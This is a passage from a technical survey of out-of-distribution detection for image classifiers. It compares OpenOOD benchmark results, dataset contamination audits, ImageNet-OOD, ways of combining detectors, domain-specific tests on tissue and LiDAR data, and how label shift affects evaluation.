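The separation is incomplete because TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images. A tuned detector has therefore been tuned on images in the style of one test collection, though not on its test classes.

The two versions also define FPR95 in opposite ways. In the first it is the missed detection rate, and in version 1.5 it is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Rates copied from the v1.5 leaderboard are therefore false alarm rates. These include the rates that the RankOOD paper lists for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, which fall from 54.8% to 30.7% and which an earlier section described as missed detections.

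### The four benchmarks

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class dataset, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less computation. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images.

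The CIFAR benchmarks divide their test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by image content. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because they also contain objects, while the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a division by content, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how poorly detectors performed on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

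### Scores across the families

The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent, for some of the roughly 40 methods in the 2023 results. The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Family | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | threshold-based | 88.03 / 90.73 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | threshold-based | 87.58 / 91.21 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
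| Mahalanobis | threshold-based | 84.20 / 89.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | threshold-based | 89.80 / 92.20 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| k-nearest neighbours | threshold-based | 90.64 / 92.96 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | threshold-based | 88.68 / 93.48 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | threshold-based | 87.11 / 90.42 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | threshold-based | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| LogitNorm | model-based | 92.33 / 96.74 | 74.62 / 91.54 |
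| CIDER | model-based | 90.71 / 94.71 | 68.97 / 92.18 |
| Outlier Exposure | model-based | 94.82 / 96.00 | not tested |

No method has the best scores on every dataset. ASH scores best on ImageNet-1K but worst on CIFAR-10, where it trails the plain softmax score by more than 12 points on both tests. All the model-based entries are retrained classifiers because OpenOOD leaves out generative detectors.

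Changing how the network is trained improves detection on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm beats the best threshold-based method by about three points on far-OOD images, and rotation prediction reaches 92.7% on near-OOD images, two points above nearest neighbours. Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. LogitNorm falls below the softmax score on near-OOD images, while Generalized ODIN, which retrains the network with a modified output layer, has a far-OOD AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 82.9% for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

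On ImageNet-1K, threshold-based methods lead both tests, but the comparison included fewer competing methods. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train VOS and NPOS on the full dataset. They left out methods that train on outliers because they struggled to find outlier images that did not overlap with the test classes. Where no official network was available, they fine-tuned an ordinary one for only 30 epochs.

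ImageNet-200 gives a fairer comparison, since most of the methods could be trained in full. Most training methods did no better than threshold-based ones there either, but model-based methods had the top scores. Outlier Exposure reached 84.8% on near-OOD images, compared with 83.7% for the best threshold-based method, and NPOS reached 94.5% on far-OOD images, compared with 93.9% for ASH. These small margins suggest that the families perform similarly at this scale.

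In OpenOOD's common set-up, a network trained with VOS reaches 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet-200 and a near-OOD AUROC of 82.5%. The doubtful, much lower figures from the BootOOD paper discussed earlier therefore came from a failed training run.

### Outliers and augmentation

Outlier Exposure raises the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between the method's training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Both consist of ImageNet photographs, though of different classes. On far-OOD images, which look quite different, Outlier Exposure reaches 81.4% and trails several methods that use no outliers.

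Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. AugMix, for instance, blends each image with several distorted versions of itself. It was designed to help classifiers cope with corrupted images, but it also improves OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, it raises the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score from 76.0% to 77.5% and that of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest near-OOD figure in the 2023 results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes the network rely less on accidental features, which OOD images may share.

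The benefit of a training method depends on the detection score it is paired with. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, raises near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with the softmax score but lowers it from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH.

### Other architectures

Vision transformers classify ImageNet more accurately than a ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76%), but Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in out-of-distribution detection. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) extended the comparison to more networks. The table shows AUROC (%) averaged over the five ImageNet-1K test sets.

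| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 83.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 80.9 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 22.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

ASH performs far below chance on two of these networks, so it ranks most OOD images as more familiar than known ones. RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's own method, replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation for known images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It needs no tuning and its performance varies least between networks, but it scores nearly four points below SCALE on the ResNet-50.

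They also checked the explanation for SCALE's success, which relies on the assumption that known images activate the features more evenly than OOD images. The assumption failed in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups. In those three, pruning small activations separated known from OOD images better than scaling did over a broad range of settings, contrary to Xu and colleagues' conclusion.

### Known images under new conditions

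In the standard tests, every image of a known class comes from the same source as the training data. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test adds images of known classes under covariate shift, which a good detector should accept. For ImageNet, these images come from ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs).

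Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups and detects unfamiliar images within each, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result was 69.7%, from a network trained with AugMix and paired with a score that compares features with a stored pattern for each class.

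The averages understate the problem. The test adds about 50,000 shifted images to 45,000 ordinary ones, and the AUROC for the mixture is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. The softmax score's AUROC on the mixture is 60.8%, so its AUROC on the shifted images alone must be about 47%. This means the detector tends to score a drawing of a known animal as at least as unfamiliar as a photograph of a new one.

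Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors should not flag shifted images, because a person would still recognise the animal and a flag discards the classifier's answer. With this classifier, however, flagging a shifted image would prevent an error about two times in three. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, and the same arithmetic puts its accuracy on the shifted images at about 35%. Accepting shifted images makes more sense when the classifier can still identify them correctly.

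### CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues also compared two networks with much broader pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same transformer architecture. CLIP classified images by their similarity to the class names. DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection without labels, used a linear output layer trained on ImageNet.

CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, in both the standard and the full-spectrum test, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every detection test and in accuracy. The trial used only the softmax and maximum-logit scores, so it gives little evidence of how well detectors designed for CLIP would do.

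Later detectors that use broad pretraining have nearly solved some far-OOD tests, but near-OOD tests remain difficult. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reached an AUROC of 100% on MNIST (far-OOD) and 91.8% on CIFAR-100 (near-OOD). With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10.

### The leaderboard since 2023

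The 2023 scores are now mainly a historical baseline. The official leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), opened with six rankings, one for each of the four standard benchmarks and two for full-spectrum tests. According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's page, v1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, but the software supported more than 60 methods, including newer ones such as SCALE and NCI.

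On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, SCALE scored 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD images, beating every 2023 score obtained without augmentation. Recent tables tend to combine results from several sources. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its comparison figures partly from the leaderboard and partly from the papers that introduced each method. This partly brings back the problem OpenOOD was meant to solve, because each group tunes and runs its own method.

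Training methods still lead on small datasets. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) train a second network to match both the class ranking and the probabilities that a first network gives each image. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved FPR95 compared with ordinary training, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. It also had a lower FPR95 than RankOOD on all three datasets tested, and its classification accuracy was up to 5.3 points higher.

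The same paper reports that the best OpenOOD detectors still wrongly flag about 30% of known images. That wording matches the v1.5 definition of FPR95, but the paper defines ID images as positive, so the ambiguity about which class counts as positive remains.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 OOD images from the ImageNet validation set itself, so detectors can't rely on differences between photo collections to identify them. For the 21 threshold-based detectors it compares, these images were significantly harder than existing test sets.

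### How the training recipe changes the ranking

OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K ranking is based mostly on one ResNet-50 with one set of weights. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 threshold-based detectors on 56 versions of that network. All were trained on ImageNet, but with different augmentations, contrastive pretraining, longer schedules or adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The eight OOD sets included the five from OpenOOD, two sets of simple greyscale images and a group of synthetic images.

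Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard network, about 76%, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so accuracy hardly predicts detection above that level.

In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector by itself. Choosing a detector without considering the network therefore ignores one of the largest influences on AUROC.

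SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but its scores varied widely. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all scored at or near their own best on the standard network, for which their inventors probably designed them. Training recipes that blend images or soften labels change the activation patterns these methods rely on. Methods based on distances or feature statistics were more stable, and the study recommends them for networks with unusual training.

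The study also measured how well detectors separate out-of-distribution images from known images that the classifier gets wrong. The softmax score partly detects how hard an image is to classify, so its AUROC fell from 90.7% against correctly classified known images to 67.7% against misclassified ones. The AUROC for nearest neighbours fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%.

Gram, a 2020 method that checks correlations between features in several layers, was one of the most stable detectors, with an average AUROC of about 90%. This is hard to reconcile with OpenOOD v1.5, which lists Gram at 61.7% for near-OOD and 79.7% for far-OOD images on the standard ResNet-50. Even perfect scores on the other two types of OOD image would bring the average over the four types to only 85%. The two studies evidently ran different versions of the method, so using standard datasets doesn't guarantee comparable results.

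### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, a combination may do better than any one of them. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, tested this with 28 scores. One of their methods computes the share of known images that score no higher than the new image on every detector at once:

$$F(s_1, \dots, s_d) = P(S_1 \le s_1, \dots, S_d \le s_d)$$

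Suppose an image is at the 90th percentile of known images on two independent scores. At a 5% false alarm rate, neither score would flag it. Multiplying the percentiles gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which only about 2% of known images exceed, so the combined score flags it. The combination helps only because the two scores carry different information. If they always agreed, 10% of known images would exceed the combined value, and the image would pass.

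The table compares the best single score with the best combination the researchers found, by AUROC.

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% → 91.1% | 93.3% → 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% → 82.2% | 86.6% → 90.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.8% → 88.3% | 93.0% → 95.8% |

Combining more than four scores brought little or no further gain. The best combinations usually mixed different types of score, such as a nearest-neighbour score with a logit-based one.

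These gains are optimistic because Novello and colleagues chose the combinations using half of the images from each OOD test collection and tested them on the other half. Their second experiment is more relevant to a team that has no examples of the new classes, because they chose the combinations using OpenOOD's training outliers instead. Many of these combinations still offered a better balance of near-OOD and far-OOD detection than any single score.

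### Selecting a detector for the domain

The ranking of detectors on everyday photographs can reverse on other kinds of image. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) applied nine detectors to the same CLIP model on two tasks. One was to separate 100 ImageNet classes from photographs of plants, and the other was to separate microscope images of five types of colorectal tissue from those of three others.

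| Detector | AUROC, photographs | AUROC, tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Maximum concept matching | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| Largest softmax probability | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% |

Mahalanobis distance, one of the weakest methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, was the best of the nine on tissue images. All the detectors scored higher with a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, but the confidence-based ones were still the weakest.

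SABRE chooses detectors with the help of a small labelled sample from the new domain, normally 150 images. It measures each detector's AUROC $A$ on the sample and gives it the weight

$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

so a detector at or below chance drops out. Three language-model agents then decide which detectors to run on each image, usually two or three, and SABRE averages their scores with these weights.

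On the tissue test, SABRE reached an AUROC of 76.3%. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, so the agents' choices did not improve accuracy. Running all nine detectors gave 78.7% with the weights and 68.6% without them. The measurement on labelled images was the useful part, and 50 images were enough for it.

A simpler rule would be to use whichever detector does best on the labelled sample. Five of the nine scored above 75% on tissue, so this rule should do about as well as SABRE. But both approaches need examples of OOD images, and the sample here came from the same three tissue types as the test. A hospital could collect examples of tissue types it knows are missing from the classifier's list, but not of types nobody has anticipated.

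### Class proportions stay fixed

None of the standard tests varies the proportions of the known classes. The CIFAR and ImageNet test sets have equal or nearly equal numbers of images per class, so every AUROC published on them describes an even mix of classes. The formal definition of OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5 also excludes label shift, because it requires the data to fall where the known distribution has practically no probability.

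The full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K changes the class proportions, though unintentionally. ImageNet-R adds about 30,000 images from only 200 of the thousand classes, which raises those classes' share of the known images from 20% to about 45%. Some of the change in AUROC could therefore come from label shift, and the published averages can't separate this effect from that of covariate shift.

Changing the mix of animals can reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 95% for zebras and 80% for impala, while detector B has 88% and 86%. On an even mix, A leads by 87.5% to 87.0%. If impala make up 90% of the animals, B leads by 86.2% to 81.5%. Many differences on the leaderboard are smaller than this 5.2-point change in the gap between A and B.

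OpenOOD could easily report this effect. Anyone with the saved scores and labels could compute the AUROC for each class and reweight the results for any mix of classes, without running a network again.

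## Checks on the benchmarks, and evidence from field data

A benchmark measures the detection of new classes only if its OOD images contain no objects from the known classes. This is hard to guarantee with ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much of what people photograph. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of eleven popular test sets. The auditors left out unclear images and found objects from ImageNet classes in every set.

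| Test set | Images with known objects | Missed detection rate of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | 36% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 26% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

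The last column is a rough calculation for a detector that flags every image without a known object and accepts 95% of those with one, the same rate as for ordinary ImageNet photographs. SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so some of the poor near-OOD results on that benchmark come from the test images and not from the detectors.

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. In other cases the picture happens to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

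Contamination penalises good classifiers for recognising in-distribution objects in OOD test images. One OOD image shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, so the test counted a missed detection. A ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but the test credited it with a correct detection because its softmax confidence was low enough to flag the image.

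A detector can also score better on these tests than it should. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues failed to flag only 10.9% of the Textures images, although about a quarter of the images in that dataset show known objects. It must have flagged more than half of the images with known objects, and the test counted each of these mistakes as a correct detection.

Removing the contaminated images improved two scores applied to a vision transformer. On Species, softmax improved by 25.6% and the Mahalanobis distance by 33.2%, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

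### NINCO and the change in rankings

To build a clean test set, the auditors chose 64 classes outside ImageNet, 35 of them from Species, and inspected every image themselves. They interpreted ImageNet's categories broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans, even though the keywords for ImageNet's orangutan class include the scientific name of the Bornean species. Next to each image, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes as a reminder of what to look for. They discarded images in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, images they could not decide on, and images that did not show the object from the new class, such as photographs of animal tracks. The remaining images make up NINCO.

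With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset of about 21,000 classes, ViM was the best detector on the older test sets. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first, and relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. Among networks using the softmax score, transformers pretrained with CLIP did best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, beat them on NINCO. Contamination may not explain all of these changes, because NINCO also contains different classes.

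The best detector on one network can be among the worst on another. The table gives the missed detection rate on NINCO, averaged over the 64 classes.

| Score | ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 77.9% |
| Energy with ReAct | 38.5% | 97.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 85.9% |
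| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 69.5% |

Even the ViT with Mahalanobis distance failed to detect 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A network can learn such distinctions if its training requires them. A ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, classified 92% of the fur seal images correctly.

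The auditors also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, and a detector failed a test if it missed more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis missed every plain black, white and grey image. A camera trap with a covered lens could produce such images, and a high score on natural photographs does not show whether a detector would miss them.

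### Separating new classes from changes in appearance

Most NINCO images come from collections other than ImageNet, so a detector might pick up differences in style as well as in content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reduced this problem by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which shares ImageNet's collection process. They removed classes that overlap with ImageNet's in the WordNet hierarchy, such as frozen dessert, which overlaps with ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy classifies them inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that a person could distinguish from ImageNet's and six more removing mislabelled images.

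ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Later work, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), uses both this set and NINCO. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, which makes it cleaner but means it can't be used to test how well a detector would recognise them.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows the average AUROC for five of them.

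| Score | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against drawings of known classes | All classifier errors, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |

On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat softmax by three to six points. On ImageNet-OOD, which looks more like ImageNet, the advantage almost disappears. In the third column, the images to accept come from ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions, and every score is below 50%, as OpenOOD's full-spectrum test implied for softmax. ViM rates a drawing of a known object as more suspicious than a photograph of a new one 64% of the time.

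Yang and colleagues checked whether drawings were easier to detect only because they are less like ImageNet than the new classes are. They compared groups of images at similar distances from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a separate network, and Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the drawings better. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident, and by softmax score the image still ranked as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD. Under ViM, that share fell from over 99% to 62%.

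On networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class, the detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance. This suggests that low-level image statistics alone can drive some scores.

The study shows that part of the progress on older test sets came from detecting changes in appearance. It doesn't rule out that newer scores sometimes help with new classes, because it covers only convolutional networks and uses the settings that the scores' inventors recommended, which may suit some of the 13 networks badly. ReAct, for instance, fell 16 points below softmax on ImageNet-OOD.

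### Open-set recognition and Outlier Exposure at scale

Open-set recognition has nearly the same task as OOD detection. Its tests usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD detection tests usually take the unknown images from another dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

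Outlier Exposure performed best on the small datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC on six OOD sets from 94.4% to 98.6%. On four open-set tests, it raised the average from 90.3% to 93.6%.

The advantage disappeared on larger tests with unknown ImageNet classes, bird species, car models and aircraft types. Ordinary training reached an average AUROC of 84.1%. Outlier Exposure reached 81.0% with scenes from Places as outliers and 74.2% with YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs. (The last two averages were recalculated from the individual test results, because the paper's averages of 80.8% and 71.1% don't match those results.) The Places version did slightly better than ordinary training on the ImageNet classes but much worse on birds.

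Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training outliers were to the OOD test images. On the small benchmarks, the test images' nearest neighbours were mostly training outliers. On the large ones they often were not, and detection got worse as the distance between test images and training outliers grew. This fits the theory of training on outliers and helps explain why the method's original results were so strong.

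Wang and colleagues recommend scores that depend on the size of the logits, such as the maximum logit and energy. On the large tests with ordinarily trained models, however, softmax and the maximum logit both averaged 80.7% on new classes. The maximum logit's advantage came from images of known classes under new conditions, where it reached 77.9%, compared with 75.5% for softmax. Wang and colleagues count flagging such images as a success, but it counts as an error in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. The ImageNet part of these tests also uses the heavily contaminated SSB sets.

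### What should a detector flag?

These studies disagree about scores partly because they were designed for different goals. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars in daylight. A bicycle is a new class for this system. At night, the system may recognise even familiar objects less reliably. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a separate detector for each kind of change.

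Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), propose a single goal instead. A detector should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, for any reason. This goal and the traditional one agree about new classes but not about misclassified images of known ones:

| Photograph | Flag new classes | Flag classifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark, not on the list | flag | flag |
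| Zebra at night, named correctly | accept | accept |
| Zebra at night, named "impala" | accept | flag |
| Ordinary impala, named "zebra" | accept | flag |

The main argument is that the right treatment of an unusual image depends on the classifier. A standard ResNet-50 correctly named 36.2% of the ImageNet-R drawings, compared with 60.6% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 87.7% for a larger CLIP model. Rejecting all the drawings would discard many correct answers from the larger CLIP model, while accepting them all would let through mostly wrong answers from the standard ResNet-50.

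Averly and Chao found that the softmax score was generally best at separating correct from incorrect answers on known classes. For new classes, no score was best on every network. They also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images instead of 95% of all known images. The threshold can then be stricter, because it no longer has to accept known images that the classifier gets wrong. This lowered the missed detection rate for new classes with every score they tested, most of all with softmax.

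The last column of the ImageNet-OOD table supports their finding about softmax. The maximum logit beat softmax at detecting new classes but did worse when misclassified ImageNet photographs also had to be flagged. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. The maximum logit differed only in scoring misclassified images of known classes as more familiar, which improves new-class detection but makes errors harder to catch.

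Yang and colleagues nevertheless defend new-class detection, because a system that learns new classes over time has to find examples of them. A camera-trap team looking for unlisted species has the same need. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show new species and the classifier misnames 10% of the other 9,900. A perfect error detector would flag 1,090 photographs, of which only 9% would show new species. A perfect new-class detector would flag just the 100 photographs of new species, leaving 990 wrong names in the data.

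Label shift also affects the two goals differently. If a classifier misclassifies 2% of zebras and 20% of impala, its error rate on known animals is 11% when the two species are equally common and 18% when impala make up 90%. Under Averly and Chao's goal, the detector should flag more animals after this shift, even though no new species has appeared.

### Do confidence and distance measure novelty?

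*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* criticises OOD detectors using examples and experiments with new classes. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that happens to distinguish cats from dogs. In one experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the new class. The network had not been trained to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

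A three-class classifier is an extreme case, since separating a thousand classes requires learning far more detail. The researchers therefore tested larger networks too. They trained a linear classifier on features of both known and OOD images to estimate how much information the features contain. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 95%. They describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. Ordinary detectors did worse than the linear classifier, which supports the weaker claim that they fail to use information the features contain.

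Detection is difficult partly because it is hard to know which features to use. Keeping only the most useful feature directions for a given OOD set improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse, so choosing the directions requires examples of the OOD images.

For confidence scores, the paper's example is ImageNet photographs that show several known objects. The classifier rightly gives no single label high confidence, and these scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The paper's example of the opposite error is the "striped" images from Textures, on which detectors performed at about chance. This example is weaker because *In or Out?* found that many of those images show zebras, so accepting them may be correct.

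The researchers also reply to several proposed remedies:

- **An extra class for outliers** works only for similar objects. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice.
- **Outlier Exposure** lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on known classes under new conditions by more than 10%.
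- **Ensembles and similar methods** measure uncertainty about the network's weights. More training data reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't stop new classes from arriving.

Much of this criticism is weaker under Averly and Chao's goal, because uncertainty about the label is a sensible sign that the label may be wrong, whatever the reason. Relying on uncertainty still fails when the network is confidently wrong, as with the aeroplane. For a team that specifically wants to find new species, the criticism still applies and is a reason to prefer methods that learn from outliers or from unlabelled deployment images.

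### Driving and medical data

LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser pulses and produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. In a car, a network labels each point as road, building, bicycle and so on. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where an ordinary network labels an armchair on the road as road surface.

Many earlier LiDAR tests used rare or unlabelled classes from driving datasets as OOD objects. Li and colleagues criticise these as mostly repetitive roadside items, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. They tested their method on STU, a benchmark with annotated real road hazards, and on the driving dataset SemanticKITTI.

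Their network has two logits for each known class, one for the class itself and one for an outlier counterpart. The score is

$$S(x) = W(x)\,\log \frac{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\ell_i}}$$

If the exponentials add up to 9 for the known logits and 1 for the outlier logits, the logarithm is 0.11, and if the two sums are swapped, it is 2.30. The weight $W$ comes from a small network that compares the logits with patterns learned for each class. It is meant to correct for class sizes, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. Roads and buildings produce most of the points, and bicycles very few. Because the weight is never below 1, it can lower a bicycle's score only relative to other scores, by raising those.

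The training outliers come from the recordings themselves. The method selects a patch of road and raises part of it with smooth random noise to create an irregular object on the surface. It also uses the unlabelled roadside items, but with a softer target, so that the network doesn't just memorise specific objects such as rubbish bins.

On STU, the method reached an average precision of 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best. Average precision, much like AUPR, summarises precision over all thresholds, so a high score is hard to reach when hazards are small. If an armchair makes up 100 of 100,000 points, and a detector flags 90% of those points and 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of the points it flags belong to the armchair.

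Li and colleagues address unequal class sizes but not label shift. They take their class patterns from the training data, but the share of bicycles changes when a car drives from a motorway into a city centre. They also report that correcting with fixed class proportions, as methods for long-tailed photo datasets do, was not enough for LiDAR.

The SABRE experiment on tissue images showed that detector rankings based on everyday photographs may not hold in medicine. Both this experiment and Garg and colleagues' tests on tumours and skin diseases used existing collections and treated some of the classes as new. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the class proportions changed only artificially. Neither study followed a detector through routine clinical use.

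Measuring a detector in use takes a lot of expert time because experts have to check the inputs it accepts as well as those it flags. If a detector misses 25% of new species, estimating that rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 75 photographs of new species. If one photograph in a hundred shows a new species, the team would have to label about 7,500 consecutive photographs. Those labels would also give the proportions of the known species, so the same study could measure label shift.

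### Deliberately altered inputs

Natural test images don't show how a detector responds to someone trying to mislead it. Like classifiers, detectors are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to an input, which can make an OOD input look familiar or a known one look unfamiliar. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes defences against inputs designed to evade the detector from methods that handle both ordinary OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier. Methods of the second kind may leave the detector itself open to attack, so a team that expects deliberate misuse also needs to test the detector against altered inputs.
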